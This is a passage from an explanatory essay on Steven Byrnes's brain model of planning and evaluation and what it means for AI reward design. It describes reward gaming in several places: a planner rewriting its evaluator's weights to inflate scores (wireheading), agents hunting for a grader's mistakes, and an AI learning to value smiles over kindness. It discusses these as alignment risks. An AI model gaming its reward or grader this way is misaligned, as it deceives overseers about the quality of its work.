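$$\text{Assessor: change } w \text{ to reduce } (r - V_w(t))^2$$

$$\text{Generator: change } t \text{ to increase } V_w(t)$$

Suppose the woman expects the gym to be worth 6, but it turns out to be worth -2. An assessor that corrects half of its error lowers the estimate to 2, which gives the generator a reason to suggest something else. If the generator could change w as well, it could raise the estimate to 7, 8, and as high as it would go, without finding her a better way to spend the evening. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the reward areas of their own brains through a wire.

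### What is known and what is conjecture

*Asterisk* lists several findings that fit the model. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A set of inherited drives might need more kinds of cell than a general-purpose learner, which could reuse the same few. But these areas also control breathing, temperature and other bodily functions, which may need many kinds of cell anyway. Catherine Dulac's laboratory found better evidence that social drives begin in these areas when it identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company.

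Songbirds show that a brain can reward itself by an internal standard. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine cells signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further away, and these signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This suggests even a small brain can train many evaluators at once.

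The Thought Assessors are still a conjecture. Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of them, but he doesn't present the theory as the consensus among neuroscientists, and *Asterisk* describes it as far from validated in its details. None of these experiments disabled an assessor to see whether the animal could still plan.

### Should designers copy the brain?

Byrnes's argument supports separate learning rules for planning and evaluation. Separation also lets developers test, retrain or replace an evaluator without changing the planner. It stops the planner from altering the evaluator's estimates, but the planner can still find plans that the evaluator scores incorrectly, which was Turner's worry. Byrnes accepts that people can wirehead to some extent, and thinks a theory of the brain has to explain why they don't all do it within minutes of birth.

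Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, has a similar view of graders to Turner's. He imagines paying a resourceful woman to get high scores from a language-model judge and giving her years to practise. He expects her to become an expert in tricking language models. He is no more confident about critics, which can be wrong about new kinds of situations.

He also doubts that simple rewards would produce good values. If developers reward an AI whenever its supervisor smiles, he expects it to value smiles more than being kind, because smiles are easier to recognise and come closer to the reward. This is a problem for Turner's alternative. Turner had suggested training an agent to value diamonds by rewarding it for collecting them. That may work because people can check whether a diamond is real, but they can't check kindness so easily.

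Byrnes therefore wants more work on the reward itself. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that almost nobody who connects AI with neuroscience studies the brain's reward function, which depends mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he starts from people's social and moral drives, but says that writing good motives into code is still an unsolved problem.

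Byrnes mostly doesn't apply these warnings to today's language models, because he thinks they choose what to do mainly by imitating people. A reader of his work on the brain asked whether language models might be Thought Generators without Thought Assessors, able to write sentences but not to judge them. Byrnes replied that people's writing comes from the whole brain, so a model that imitates it also imitates the results of their judgement. If he is right, an AI system can acquire some judgement without a separate evaluator. The damaged Qwen model is also some evidence for this, although its value neurons may not have been evaluators.

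### What the patients add

Lesion studies can show whether a brain can lose one ability and keep another, but not which design makes an AI safer. An agent might spend all its time looking for its grader's mistakes even if engineers could easily remove the grader. Another might have good values that nobody could separate from its planning. Even Byrnes's argument doesn't imply that brain damage would impair one ability and spare the other, because two learners with different rules could share the same patch of tissue.

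His map also complicates the usual account of vmPFC patients. He assigns the cortex, which includes the vmPFC, roughly to the Thought Generator, and places most of the Thought Assessors in the striatum. Taken literally, this would mean the patients had damaged planning and intact evaluators. That fits the patients who imagined the future in little detail, but not those who kept changing their minds about which puppy or painting they preferred. The model could explain both if the assessors depend on information from the damaged area, since an assessor with poor information would give unreliable scores. But a model that can explain both results is hard to test with vmPFC patients alone.

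Byrnes has also guessed what would happen if the evaluators and the Steering Subsystem rated every thought the same. He would expect something like mania if every thought seemed excellent, and something like depression if every thought seemed terrible, though he stresses that he is no expert on either. Elliot's eagerness to invest looks a little like mania, but he also struggled to choose a restaurant, which would be unlikely if every plan seemed excellent to him.
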